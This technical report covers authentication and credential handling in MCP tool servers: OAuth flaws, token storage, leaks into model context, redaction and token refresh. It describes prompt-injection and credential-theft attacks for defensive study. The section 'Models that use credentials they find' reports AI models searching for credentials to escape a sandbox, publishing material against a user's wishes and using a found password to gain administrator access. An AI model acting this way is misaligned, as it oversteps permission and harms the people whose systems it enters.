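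Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) bars the server from sending these credentials to the client. The server also can't use URL mode to authorize the client's access to the server itself, which the ordinary MCP login still handles.

URL mode keeps the secret away from the agent, but the user still has to trust the server, because a malicious server can send the user to a fake login page. Clients should highlight the domain and warn about suspicious addresses, such as those that use lookalike characters from other alphabets.

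An attacker can also abuse an honest server, just as they can a hosted agent, by starting a login and getting someone else to complete it. If Alice sends her connection link to Bob, another user of the tracker, and he approves, the server may store his code host tokens under her name.

For this reason, the link in the example leads to the tracker's own website instead of directly to the code host. The page checks Bob's login session, finds that the request belongs to Alice, and stops. The server must not identify the user from information in the link, because an attacker could change it.

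The July revision changed how the client learns that the user has finished. In the November 2025 version, which introduced URL mode, each request had an `elicitationId`, and the server could notify the client when the user was done. The revision removed both the ID and the notification. The client now repeats the original tool call, and the server either returns the result or asks for input again. An `accept` response from the client means only that the user agreed to open the page.

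The server can recognise the repeated call by giving the client a value called `requestState`, which the client sends back unchanged. The value poses a similar risk to OAuth's `state` because it passes through software the server doesn't control. AWS tells users of its MCP gateway to secure it. A signature would reveal changes, but the server also has to check that the value belongs to the user making the call.

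### Tokens that work only with a key

Audience checks stop a malicious server from using a token elsewhere, but a thief who copies the token from a log can still use it at the server it was issued for. WorkOS's *DPoP (RFC 9449) explained* (2026) also mentions leaks through malicious browser extensions and proxies that decrypt traffic.

Fett, Campbell and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, tie the token to a cryptographic key. The client creates a key pair and uses the private key to sign its token request. The authorization server links the access token to the matching public key. From then on, the client sends a newly signed proof with every request. For a call to the tracker, the proof might contain:

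```json
{
  "jti": "-BwC3ESc6acc2lTc",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://mcp.tracker.example/mcp",
  "iat": 1796400060,
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)"
}
```

`htm` and `htu` are the request's method and address, `iat` is the time, and `jti` is a unique identifier. The tracker checks the signature against the key linked to the token, then checks that the proof matches this request and token.

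DPoP would also stop the attack described at the start of this section, even if the authorization server ignored `resource`. The agent would send the attacker a token and a proof for `tools.attacker.example`. The attacker can't use that proof at the tracker, and can't sign a new one without the agent's private key. Fett and colleagues consider this more robust than audience restrictions, which many organisations have found too cumbersome to deploy. DPoP only protects the tracker if the tracker checks the proof instead of accepting the token as an ordinary bearer token.

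The proof doesn't cover the body of the request. An MCP client sends every tool call as a `POST` to the same address, so a proof for listing issues would also be valid for a request to create one. An attacker who captured a token and a fresh proof could send a different call within the time limit. The tracker can prevent this by storing each `jti` and rejecting any proof that reuses one.

DPoP doesn't protect against an attacker who controls the client. Malicious code in the client can sign its own requests even if it can't copy the key. It can also prepare proofs with future dates and send them to the attacker, unless the server requires each proof to include a recent value that the server chose. Prompt injection is even simpler for the attacker, because the model generates a harmful call and the client signs it like any other.

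MCP doesn't yet include DPoP. The July revision requires clients to send tokens in a `Bearer` header, and a proposal to add DPoP, SEP-1932, has been under review. The *2026 MCP Roadmap* listed it among topics the core maintainers would review as time permitted but weren't actively pursuing. The later *MCP Roadmap* set a goal of finalising DPoP and encouraging its adoption, and assigned the work to an Agent Identity working group that had yet to form.

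## What measurements of deployed tool servers found

The protections described so far work only if operators build them into their servers and login systems. In May 2026, a team led from Fudan University in Shanghai published a large test of whether they do, *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues). The team counted how many public servers required a credential, then tested 119 of them for nine kinds of OAuth flaw.

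### How many servers require a credential

The team searched for traces of MCP, such as the header `mcp-session-id`, on FOFA and Shodan, search engines that index internet-connected machines instead of web pages. This produced 28,715 candidate addresses. A script sent MCP's opening message to each address and kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Two researchers checked 100 of these by hand and found that one wasn't an MCP server.

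| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

MCP allows servers without authentication, so a server counted in the first row is not necessarily a mistake. Most of the open servers the team examined at random were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, where anyone could query more than 5,000 records containing names, phone numbers and addresses. The study doesn't estimate how many other open servers expose private data.

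Even a demonstration server can be dangerous to whoever hosts it. For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) scanned public servers in July and found 687 tools that required no credential and whose names and descriptions suggested that they ran shell commands. Padilla blames the standard setup route, which produces an open HTTP server unless the developer adds authentication. Many of these servers were short-lived, with 41.6% of those confirmed on 21 July gone three days later.

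Other counts vary widely, mainly because each used a different list of servers. Bloomberry (2026) looked for company subdomains such as `mcp.yourcompany.com`. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026) sampled two public directories. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) randomly sampled 1,000 entries from the official MCP registry. *MCP Server Security Best Practices & OAuth Guide (2026 Data)* (Aleinikov, 2026) used data from the AllMCPs service.

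| Study | Date of data or publication | Servers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sohail | June 2025 | 76 | 63 required authentication, 7 were open |
| Bloomberry | March 2026 | Company subdomains | 38.7% required none |
| Zhou and colleagues | May 2026 | 7,973 | 40.55% required none |
| Padilla | July 2026 | 414 | 91.8% lacked OAuth |
| Wang and colleagues | November 2026 | 1,000 | 275 required authentication, 549 answered without it |
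| Aleinikov | December 2026 | 8,774 | 53% required none |

Padilla's 91.8% figure is a poor guide to how many servers use OAuth because the audit excluded servers that returned an authentication error to the first message. Servers with OAuth normally return this error to clients that haven't authenticated.

In Sohail's sample, by contrast, 63 of the 76 servers that responded required authentication. Fifty-six of the 76 ran on Smithery, a hosting platform that puts an OAuth login in front of every server. Of those, 53 required authentication and the other three failed to connect. Only 10 of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere required it. Sohail couldn't establish whether the platform caused the difference, because careful developers may prefer Smithery. But when a platform turns authentication on by default, developers don't each have to decide whether to add it.

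The figures from Wang and colleagues also need careful interpretation, because a server can answer the opening message and still protect its tools. The researchers didn't call any tools, but they requested tool lists from the 149 servers that supported the newest protocol version. At least 108 returned their lists without requiring a credential.

Studies of source code give much lower figures for OAuth. Astrix Security's *State of MCP Server Security 2025* found that 88% of the servers in its sample of code repositories needed credentials, mostly static ones. Arcade's *State of MCP Tools* repeats that figure and puts OAuth at 8.5%. Such samples can include local servers, which take their credentials from the environment under MCP's rules, so a low share of OAuth is partly expected.

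### Choosing and testing the 119 servers

To test a login, the Fudan-led team needed a client identifier for each server. Dynamic Client Registration (DCR) supplies one automatically, so they kept only the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised a registration endpoint. Most of those dropped out too:

| Reason for exclusion | Servers |
|---|---|
| Duplicate of another server | 387 |
| Company access controls blocked the test | 316 |
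| Connection or execution failed | 207 |
| Registration endpoint didn't exist | 50 |
| No authentication after all | 32 |
| Login finished without any action by the user | 7 |

The remaining 119 are about 5% of the OAuth servers that the team had found.

The researchers connected Visual Studio Code's Copilot agent to each server and recorded the traffic with Burp Suite, a program for inspecting web requests. Their plugin grouped the messages into complete logins. It used `state` to match each login request with its response, and the authorization code to match that response with the token request. The plugin also had to separate two kinds of login, because 81 of the 119 servers logged in to another company's service on the user's behalf.

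Some flaws, such as a missing `state` value, were visible in the recorded traffic. To test for others, the plugin sent altered requests. It registered a client with a callback address the researchers controlled, removed the PKCE challenge, changed the redirect address or resubmitted a used code. The researchers inspected the consent pages by hand in a browser. They used their own accounts and stopped before any step that would have touched a real user's data.

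The researchers checked the plugin's 379 alerts by hand and confirmed 325, a precision of 85.75%. In 43 of the 54 false alarms, the plugin had stopped after five redirects and missed a check that the server made later. The reported recall of 99.69% is less informative because it counts only the one missed flaw that the researchers happened to notice.

These counts are more credible than raw scanner output because each alert was confirmed by hand. Schipper's *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (2026) quotes a July study, *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen, An and colleagues, 2026), in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. Chen and colleagues judged those signals unreliable.

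### The nine flaws

The study groups the flaws it found into four categories. Three come from the way MCP uses OAuth, and the fourth covers mistakes common on websites in general.

| Category | Flaw | Servers | Share of 119 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client registration | Accepts any callback address | 114 | 95.8% |
| Client registration | Accepts a client identifier that nobody registered | 12 | 10.1% |
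| Login to another service | Uses PKCE with the agent but not with the other service | 12 | 10.1% |
| Login to another service | Trusts unprotected routing data in `state` | 7 | 5.9% |
| Clients on users' machines | Allows a login without PKCE, or with the weak `plain` method | 81 | 68.1% |
| Clients on users' machines | Doesn't show the redirect address on the consent page | 72 | 60.5% |
| Common mistakes | Accepts a changed redirect address | 28 | 23.5% |
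| Common mistakes | Accepts an authorization code twice | 6 | 5.0% |
| Common mistakes | Missing or predictable `state` | 3 | 2.5% |

These rows add up to 335, although the paper gives the total as 325.

Every server tested had at least one flaw, and 39 had flaws in three or more categories. The first result is less alarming than it sounds because the team chose servers that offered dynamic client registration (DCR) to outsiders, and nearly all of them had the flaw that comes with unrestricted DCR. The result doesn't extend to the 1,310 OAuth servers that advertised no registration endpoint, or to the 316 behind company access controls, which may be better protected.

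Even setting registration aside, the researchers found a weakness in PKCE enforcement or the consent page on 102 of the 119 servers. MCP has rules for both.

### Open registration and the deceived user

The study's first case is a server that lets coding agents read a company's application errors. An attacker registers a client with the server, using a callback address such as `https://evil.example.com/cb`, and sends the victim a login link for that client. If the victim approves, the attacker receives the authorization code and can access the server as the victim.

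The authorization server has followed its standard throughout. RFC 7591, which defines DCR, permits open registration, and a server that admits unfamiliar web-based agents has to accept callback addresses it has never seen. Registration alone gives the attacker no access to anyone's data. A victim must also open the link and approve a client they never meant to connect.

That makes the consent page the main defence, but 72 of the 119 servers didn't show the callback address on it. Since 114 servers accepted any callback address, at least 67 must have had both flaws. On those servers, even a suspicious user would have struggled to spot the attack, because the attacker also chooses the client's name.

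Zhou and colleagues recommend that authorization servers accept only approved patterns of callback address. This would stop the attack, but it would also shut out legitimate web-based agents that the operator doesn't know, and operators offer DCR to admit such agents. The researchers also recommend moving to Client ID Metadata Documents, which would at least let the consent page show the attacker's real domain.

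The study led to nine CVE identifiers, which are entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Seven are for open registration, one is for the exposed customer database, a flaw that did not involve OAuth, and one is for the third case study.

### What PKCE would have changed

In the third case, a server for editing documents and projects accepted a redirect address that differed from the registered one and allowed logins without PKCE. The attacker writes a login link that contains a genuine client's identifier, the attacker's own redirect address and no PKCE challenge. When the victim approves the login, the authorization code goes to the attacker, who redeems it without a verifier.

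An exact check of the redirect address would have stopped the takeover. Zhou and colleagues say the missing PKCE requirement helped make it possible, but enforcing PKCE wouldn't have stopped it, because an attacker who composes the login link can also choose the verifier.

In the second case, a server that manages database projects logged users in through another service and kept the agent's callback address in an unprotected `state` value, where an attacker could replace it. PKCE wouldn't have helped here either, because the attacker again starts the login. Of the 81 servers that logged users in through another service, 40 carried routing data in `state` this way, and seven of them accepted a tampered address.

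The 81 servers with weak PKCE enforcement are less exposed than the study implies. A server that supports PKCE at all still protects users whose clients send a challenge, as MCP requires, so the main danger is to users of clients that don't send one. The downgrade attack also requires a server that ignores unexpected verifiers and an agent that doesn't check `state`. The tests, as described, didn't establish either condition.

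### Ordinary OAuth providers were no better

Weak OAuth implementations are much older than MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite OAuch, a 2022 study by Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen, which tested 100 ordinary OAuth providers and found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. A PKCE downgrade worked against 43% of the providers that supported PKCE. In 2023, the same researchers found that providers were still breaking the rules.

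The two studies ran different tests on differently chosen samples, so the difference between 97% and 100% doesn't show that MCP servers are slightly worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the flaws to how quickly MCP's authorization rules changed, with developers building just enough for a login to work. But MCP's newness is unlikely to explain everything, because the OAuch providers still left gaps when their standard was ten years old. Open registration is the problem most specific to MCP, since few other systems expect agents and servers to connect without a prior relationship.

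### Servers that don't check who is calling

Some servers log in to another service correctly, but then use their own powerful credential for every tool call they receive without checking who sent it. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026) calls this caller identity confusion. In one of the paper's examples, a server connects to Slack when it starts, and anyone who can send it a tool call can read and post messages through that account without seeing the Slack token. Unlike the confused deputy attack on an MCP proxy, this doesn't require the attacker to trick anyone into opening a link.

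The researchers examined the source code of 6,137 open-source servers written in Python, JavaScript or TypeScript. Their program, MCPAuthChecker, works in three stages:

1. It finds the code that runs when a tool call arrives. Servers register their tools in many different ways, so the program has to recognise several patterns.
2. It follows each path from there to a sensitive operation, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for a permission check on the way.
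3. If a check exists but may depend on an earlier caller's login, it runs the server and sends test calls to see whether they succeed.

The paper classed 2,846 servers, or 46.4%, as insecure. Its breakdown seems to cover only about 5,400 servers, of which 2,554 were secure, so the insecure share of those classified is closer to 53%. It found 1,279 servers that had tools with no permission check, 242 that checked once and stored the result, and 1,639 that checked while running but relied on shared memory or applied the check inconsistently. A server could fall into more than one group.

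Servers with more than 1,000 GitHub stars were less likely to be secure (34.8%) than those with 50 or fewer (48.1%). The researchers separately examined 87 popular MCP-related projects and found that eight had authentication flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

In a hand-checked sample of 100 projects, the program detected 92.3% of the authorization logic in Python and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript. A missed check can make a secure server look insecure, so the total may be somewhat too high.

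A bigger uncertainty is how many of these servers an attacker could reach. The study assumes that the attacker can send tool calls to a server that already has access to something valuable. That is realistic for a server on a network. A local server that uses stdio normally takes messages only from the harness that started it, so there is little need to check the caller on every request. The same code becomes dangerous when someone puts it behind a web address, which a program such as a gateway can do without changing the code. The 46.4% therefore describes code that would be unsafe to expose on a network, and the study doesn't report how much of it people have exposed.

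Huang and colleagues suggest that servers create a separate session for each caller during MCP's opening handshake and check every later call against it. The July revision removed both the handshake and the protocol's session identifier. A remote server can instead identify the caller from the access token sent with every request and use only the upstream credentials stored for that user.

### Since the July revision

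Nobody appears to have repeated the OAuth flaw tests since the July revision came into force. In a narrower study, Wang and colleagues measured how many servers had adopted the new protocol version. They probed the same 1,000 registry entries on 24 October and 24 November 2026. In November, 549 answered without a credential. Of those, 400 supported only older versions, 123 supported both old and new versions, and 26 supported only the new one.

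Adoption had started slowly. In a preprint cited by Wang and colleagues, Sunkavalli found the new version on 3 of 188 servers about four weeks after its release. The two samples differ too much to calculate a precise growth rate. Much of the later change came from one domain, shared by 16 of the 27 servers that added the new version between October and November.

Among the servers that still accepted the old handshake in November, 17 selected the November 2024 version of MCP, which had no authentication rules. Another 103 selected the March 2025 version, which didn't yet require clients to name the server a token was for. These figures are weak evidence about OAuth in practice, because all of these servers responded without requiring a login, and an operator can update a login system separately from the MCP server. The OAuth that needs testing is on the 275 servers that required authentication,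 but the researchers deliberately did not test it.

Attackers have begun to exploit deployed servers. *MCP Security Best Practices After the Mittwald Breach* (David, 2026) describes an attack on Mittwald, a German web host whose MCP server lets customers manage their hosting accounts through an AI assistant. The attacker used a flaw in the server to read the session tokens of customers who had connected to it, and compromised 56 customer projects.

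## Where credentials are stored and how the model can come to read them

After a login succeeds, the harness stores the tokens so the user doesn't have to log in again every time the program starts. Coding agents usually store them on the user's computer, where the model can often open files and run commands with the same access as the user, unless a sandbox restricts it.

### Five places to keep a token

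Operating systems have a built-in credential store: Keychain on macOS, Credential Manager on Windows and several keyrings on Linux. It encrypts each entry and, on some systems, can restrict an entry to the program that created it. A simpler option is a plaintext file with permissions `0600`, which let only the file's owner read or change it. Some programs, such as GitHub's local MCP server, can take the token from an environment variable. Users also write tokens into the configuration file that lists their MCP servers. Hosted agents can keep tokens in an encrypted database on the vendor's servers.

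| Storage | Another program of the same user | Code in the sandbox | The model, through a file or shell tool | Backups | Logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System credential store | Sometimes, depending on the entry's access rules | Only if the sandbox can reach the store | Sometimes, by running a command | Encrypted copy | Only if a program prints the token |
| Owner-only file | Yes | If the sandbox can read the home folder | Yes | Plaintext copy | If a command prints the file |
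| Environment variable | Usually | If the sandbox inherits it | Yes, if its shell inherits it | Only if a file sets the variable | Debug output and crash reports |
| Configuration file | Yes, and sometimes other users | Yes, if it is in the project folder | Yes, often in the course of ordinary work | Plaintext copy | If a program logs its settings |
| Encrypted server database | No | No | Only if the service returns the token | Encrypted copy | If the service logs its requests |

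File permissions of `0600` protect a file from other users of the computer, but not from programs the owner runs, including an agent's shell commands.

Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025), in *The Secrets Agentic AI Leaves Behind*, found that any user of the computer could read the default configuration files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code. Infostealers, malware that collects saved credentials, already search the folders that hold such files on Windows and macOS. Moving the MCP server into a container doesn't help much, because `docker inspect` displays the container's environment variables. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) adds that automatic backups may copy configuration files to cloud storage.

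An environment variable keeps a token out of the configuration file, but users often set the variable in a shell startup file, which is plaintext too. Every command that the harness starts also inherits the variable unless the harness removes it. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes a filter in its coding agent, Codex, that removes inherited variables with KEY, SECRET or TOKEN in their names. The filter would not remove a database password stored in a variable called `DATABASE_URI`.

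A server-side database keeps the token off the user's machine, but the vendor's software still has to decrypt it for each use. A single break-in could expose many users' tokens.

### What Claude Code, Codex and VS Code do by default

On macOS, Claude Code stores its login in the Keychain. If the Keychain rejects the write, for example because it is locked during a remote terminal session, Claude Code saves the login in `~/.claude/.credentials.json` with mode `0600`. On Linux it always uses that file. On Windows it uses the equivalent file in the user's profile folder, which by default only that user's account can open. These rules come from Anthropic's *Authentication*.

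The same file can contain tokens for MCP servers. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* reports that after logins to several remote servers with version 2.1.257 on Linux, the file held their access tokens unencrypted. SecretSpec promotes its own storage tool, but its finding fits Anthropic's documentation, and any Linux user can check it by opening the file. Netwrix, a security company, found that under Windows Subsystem for Linux the permission setting doesn't protect the copy on the Windows side, which takes the mounted drive's default permissions and can be read by anyone.

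Even the Keychain's protection is disputed. Expert Insights' *Disputed Research Suggests Claude Code CLI Leaks Credentials On macOS* describes a report in which the security company Silverfort objected that a program can read Claude Code's Keychain entry without the user authenticating again, while Claude Desktop's entry requires reauthentication. Anthropic closed the report as "informative" within 19 minutes. Silverfort called the issue a design flaw rather than a vulnerability because an attacker must already be running code as the user. Agents make that condition easier to meet, because a model that follows planted instructions can run the attacker's command.

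Codex has separate settings for storing its own login and its MCP tokens. In OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*, the login setting defaults to `file`, which stores the login in plaintext in `~/.codex/auth.json`, and the MCP setting defaults to `auto`. With `auto`, Codex tries the system's credential store first and writes the tokens to `.credentials.json` if there isn't one (OpenAI's *[MCP] Add support for MCP Oauth credentials*). According to a comment in the open-source code (OpenAI's *[MCP] Add the ability to explicitly specify a credentials store*), only Codex can read its entries in the credential store unless the user grants access, while any application running as the same user can read the file.

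According to OpenAI, Codex needs to store credentials in the `auth.json` file on a build machine that logs in with a ChatGPT account. For a remote machine or container without a browser, OpenAI's *Authentication* recommends device codes, with copying `auth.json` to the machine as a fallback. It also advises users to treat the file like a password.

VS Code can ask for an API key when a server first starts and keep it in secret storage, so the configuration file contains only a reference such as `${input:api-key}`. It stores OAuth client secrets the same way. VS Code's *MCP configuration reference* also describes `.mcp.json`, a portable format for sharing servers with other Copilot programs, which can't use secret storage. If a user types a key into the settings form for a portable file, the form writes the key itself to disk, so the page tells users to enter a reference to an environment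 variable instead. *Secure secret handing for MCPs*, on Cursor's forum, gives similar advice because Cursor doesn't resolve `${input:...}` references.

VS Code's secret storage relies on the operating system's keyring. On a Linux machine without one, the underlying encryption can fall back to a key derived from a fixed password, `peanuts`, as ControlPlane's *Abusing VSCode from malicious extensions to stolen credentials part 2* shows. Because that password is public, the encryption then only obscures the data. One post, *Fedora 41 Cosmic OS keyring issue*, suggests that users do get a warning. It describes a user who had to choose between weaker encryption and logging in at every start.

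### How a secret enters the model's context

Suppose the agent's connection to the issue tracker stops working and the user asks the agent to fix it. The agent might open `.mcp.json` to check the server's address and find the token on the next line. It might print all its environment variables to check whether one is set. If it sends a test request, the error message could include the request's `Authorization` header. Or the user might paste the token into the chat. In each case, the harness would add the secret to the model's input without an attacker being involved.

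A tool can also return secrets that other people wrote down. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* attributes 28% of the leaks it recorded inside organisations to Slack, Jira, Confluence and similar services, where people paste keys while troubleshooting. An agent connected to those services can read the same messages. HashiCorp warns in *Connect AI agents to Vault using the MCP server* that its server can return stored secrets to the model, depending on what the user asks.

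MCP servers can leak credentials through careless code. In *What Happens Locally, Leaks Globally*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) analysed the source code of 10,655 servers in five programming languages. Their program looked for sensitive values, such as keys and email addresses, then traced whether each could reach a tool's result, an error message, an outgoing request or a log. It found such a path in 1,317 servers, or 12.4%. Credentials made up 56% of the sensitive items it identified. The 12.4% includes personal data and values that end up only in local logs, and a path in the code may never run, so the figure does not measure how many servers exposed secrets to a model.

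A study of agent skills went further and ran the code. Skills are packages of written instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, drew a random sample of 17,022 from a marketplace of 170,226:

1. Searches of the instructions and source code reduced the sample to 3,156 candidates.
2. The researchers ran each candidate with Claude Code in an isolated container stocked with fake credentials. They did this three times under normal conditions and three times with an attacker's text in the material that the skill processed.
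3. Three reviewers examined the 1,427 skills that behaved suspiciously and compared what each had done with what its description promised.

Of the skills sampled, 520 (3.1%) had confirmed leaks. Of these, 83 were judged malicious and the other 437 careless. The careless skills had 1,371 separate problems, 1,007 of which came from printing or logging sensitive data. One skill for Google Workspace printed both its access token and its refresh token. Developers add print and log statements to check their own work in a terminal, where nobody else sees the output, but an agent's harness captures that output and passes it to the model.

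Chen and colleagues count this as a leak even if no attacker gets the token. An attacker would still need a way to extract it, such as a prompt injection. In 237 of the carelessly written skills, the credential appeared mainly when the researchers planted hostile text.

### Where the secret goes next

Each new request usually resends the earlier conversation to the model, so a secret that enters the conversation once may be sent to the model's provider many times. The provider may keep it for as long as the account's retention terms allow. Copies also stay on the user's machine. Claude Code keeps session history in the same configuration directory as its settings, and Codex can keep a `history.jsonl` file and logs, according to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*. If a harness lets the model write notes for future sessions, the model may save the tracker's token as a useful fact and read it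 back weeks later.

In a 2025 attack known as Shai-Hulud 2, malicious JavaScript packages collected secrets from the computers that installed them. GitGuardian analysed the stolen data from 6,943 machines and found 33,185 different secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine, including shell profiles, editor settings and tool caches. Most of the machines (59%) were automated build systems, so the figures don't describe a typical laptop. GitGuardian thinks the figures understate the problem because the malware didn't search agents' memory folders.

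Secrets can also end up in public code. During 2025 GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, and 2,117 of them worked when it checked. It partly blames setup guides that show API keys inside the configuration file or on the command line. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that a template on the server directory mcp.so also led developers to expose secrets. The template showed how to configure GitHub's server, and some developers pasted in their own GitHub tokens while listing unrelated servers.

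It is less clear how much coding agents add to this. GitGuardian found a secret in 3.2% of the 2025 commits that named Claude Code as co-author, against 1.5% of all public commits. The monthly rate for Claude Code's commits peaked at 31 secrets per 1,000 commits in August and fell to 13 by December, about the same as for commits by humans alone. The yearly average shouldn't be higher than the August peak, so GitGuardian may have counted the yearly and monthly figures differently. Claude Code's commits were also about twice as long as other commits for much of the year, which could explain a good part of the gap.

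Chen and colleagues found signs of AI assistance in the history of 72% of cases where a skill's code contained a hardcoded credential. This doesn't show that the assistants were at fault without the equivalent figure for skills that had no hardcoded credential.

### Models that use credentials they find

A model can misuse a credential without any attacker involved, because the credential helps it finish a task. Anthropic documented this in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its published report on the model's testing. According to *Claude Code*, a digest of the card, earlier versions of the model searched `/proc`, where Linux exposes details of running programs, to find credentials and get around the sandbox. Sometimes they did this after Claude Code had explicitly warned them not to. An earlier version also published internal material on GitHub against the user's wishes.

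Other cases come from cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had accidentally left connected to the internet. In one, reported by SecurityWeek, Claude Opus 4.6 made its assigned target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test prevented it from stopping. It then entered a real company's system, which it mistook for part of the exercise. It found a password in the system, used it to gain administrator access, and then collected more credentials.

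Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) describes another case, in which a security company automatically installed a package that a Claude model had written. The package extracted the company's credentials and reached more of its infrastructure. By contrast, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the cloud account it had entered as unrelated to the exercise.

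The tests asked the models to break into systems, and Opus 4.6 ran without the safeguards that Anthropic normally adds to its products. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how a coding agent would behave when fixing a bug. The Claude Code episodes are closer to everyday use, though they involved versions earlier than the final model. In both settings, the credentials worked because nothing outside the model checked whether it had permission to use them.

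### Instructions to the model

The simplest defence is to tell the model to protect credentials. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works against phishing. It gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-luna, invented account details and tools for opening web pages and submitting forms. Some scenarios asked the model to log in at a given address. Others asked it only to sort an inbox in which one message might link to a fake login page. Each phishing scenario had a legitimate version, so a model couldn't do well by refusing everything. A leak counted only if the model submitted account details to the wrong address.

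All seven models leaked details in both kinds of scenario. Some instructions helped. When given the genuine domains and told to check them, most models leaked less on the direct login requests and completed more legitimate ones. But most defences that reduced leaks also hurt legitimate work, and when the user's request was worded cautiously, a model could leave almost all legitimate tasks unfinished.

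The models performed worst when a phishing message concerned something the user had to do, such as paying a bill. The correct site address was either with the account details or in an older email. The best model ignored the fake link and logged in at the right site without leaking anything in only 27.7% of cases.

In real use, a program could check a destination against a list of approved domains before submitting a password, and the result wouldn't depend on how convincing the email was. The operating system can similarly enforce some limits. On macOS and Linux, VS Code can run a local MCP server in a sandbox with a `denyRead` rule that blocks folders such as `.ssh`. The user has to list the right folders, and VS Code approves a sandboxed server's tool calls without asking.

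### Redaction and secret scanning

Redaction removes secrets from text before the model receives it. A harness can search for known formats, as in this minimal Python version for one kind of GitHub token:

```python
import re

TOKEN = re.compile(r"ghp_[A-Za-z0-9]{36}")

def redact(text):
    return TOKEN.sub("[removed]", text)
```

If a command prints the token unchanged, the model receives only `[removed]`, but if the command encodes its output in Base64, the token begins with `Z2hwX` instead of `ghp_` and the pattern no longer matches. Credentials are also encoded outside deliberate attacks. One skill in the study by Chen and colleagues contained a client secret that its developer had encoded in Base64.

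A harness can also search for the exact tokens it has stored. This catches tokens with no recognisable format but misses encoded copies, tokens split across two lines and any secret the harness has never held, such as a database password in the user's project. Broader rules produce false alarms, and Yan and colleagues had to filter out harmless names such as `tokens_used`, which counts pieces of text. Redaction also changes only what the model reads, so a script the model wrote can still read a token from a file and send it to an outside server without printing it.

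Secret scanning looks for credentials in files and commits. GitHub's push protection can block a commit before it becomes public, and GitGuardian emails developers when it finds a secret in a public commit. GitGuardian says push protection helped keep the number of secrets per repository stable as the volume of code grew. Scanners tend to miss keys from new services until someone writes a rule for them, and GitGuardian cites the 113,000 DeepSeek keys it found in 2025 as an example. It also warns against ignoring keys that a scanner can't test automatically, because that would miss 46% of the critical ones. GitGuardian sells scanning products, so it has an interest in that argument.

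By the time a scanner finds a token in a commit, the model and its provider may already have received it. Deleting the token from the file doesn't remove the other copies. After developers removed fixed credentials from 107 skill repositories, Chen and colleagues still found them in more than 50 independent copies. The owner has to revoke the credential, but often doesn't. GitGuardian retested secrets that had worked when it found them in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

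## Renewing tokens when several processes share them

When an access token expires, the agent can use its refresh token to get a new one without sending the user back to a browser. But people often run several agents on the same stored login. If two of them send the same refresh token at the same moment, the authorization server may treat the second request as theft and revoke the login.

### The refresh request

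Suppose the desktop agent's refresh token for the issue tracker is R1. When its access token expires, the agent sends R1 to the token endpoint:

```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.tracker.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=refresh_token
&refresh_token=R1
&client_id=https%3A%2F%2Fagent.example%2Foauth%2Fclient.json
&resource=https%3A%2F%2Fmcp.tracker.example%2Fmcp
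```

The server checks that it issued R1 to this client and returns new tokens:

```json
{
  "access_token": "A2",
  "token_type": "Bearer",
  "expires_in": 3600,
  "refresh_token": "R2"
}
```

A refresh can't add permissions beyond those the user approved, so step-up authorization needs a new login. According to MintMCP's *MCP fixes and known issues in Claude*, step-up authorization failed in Claude Code versions before 2.1.85 if they already had a refresh token.

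The refresh token and `expires_in` are optional in the response, and clients have mishandled the absence of each. If the server returns no new refresh token, the client should keep the old one. A reply in *OAuth rotating tokens*, a thread on Atlassian's developer forum, describes how a program can instead overwrite its stored token with an empty value and fail at the next refresh. If `expires_in` is missing, the client doesn't know the token's lifetime and can use it until the server rejects it. Before version 2.1.118, Claude Code made users log in again every hour when the server omitted this field.

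### Asking for a refresh token

Plain OAuth 2.1 has no standard way for a client to request a refresh token explicitly. A client can state in its metadata that it is able to use one, and the authorization server decides whether to issue it:

```json
"grant_types": ["authorization_code", "refresh_token"]
```

OpenID Connect adds a scope for requesting refresh tokens, `offline_access`. A Model Context Protocol (MCP) proposal reported that Cursor, Claude and VS Code weren't requesting it because they couldn't tell which authorization servers supported it. The current MCP rules recommend the `grant_types` entry and let clients add `offline_access` if the authorization server's metadata lists it. The MCP server shouldn't list it among its own scopes, because no tool needs a refresh token to work.

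A client must not assume it will receive a refresh token. RFC 9700, the IETF's security guidance for OAuth, requires an authorization server to weigh the risk before issuing refresh tokens to a client. A payroll service, for example, might decide that a desktop agent shouldn't keep access for months. The agent then has to repeat the browser login whenever its access token expires. That may take only a moment if the user is still logged in to the service, but it doesn't work for a job that runs unattended at night.

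Refresh tokens also expire. RFC 9700 recommends expiring them after a period without use, and servers may revoke them when the user changes their password or logs out. WorkOS's *OAuth token refresh has a race condition* (2026) reports that Google's tokens expire after six months of inactivity, or after seven days if the application is still in testing with an external consent screen. It lists Microsoft's default as 90 days for most logins, so an agent that prepares a quarterly report may need a new login each time.

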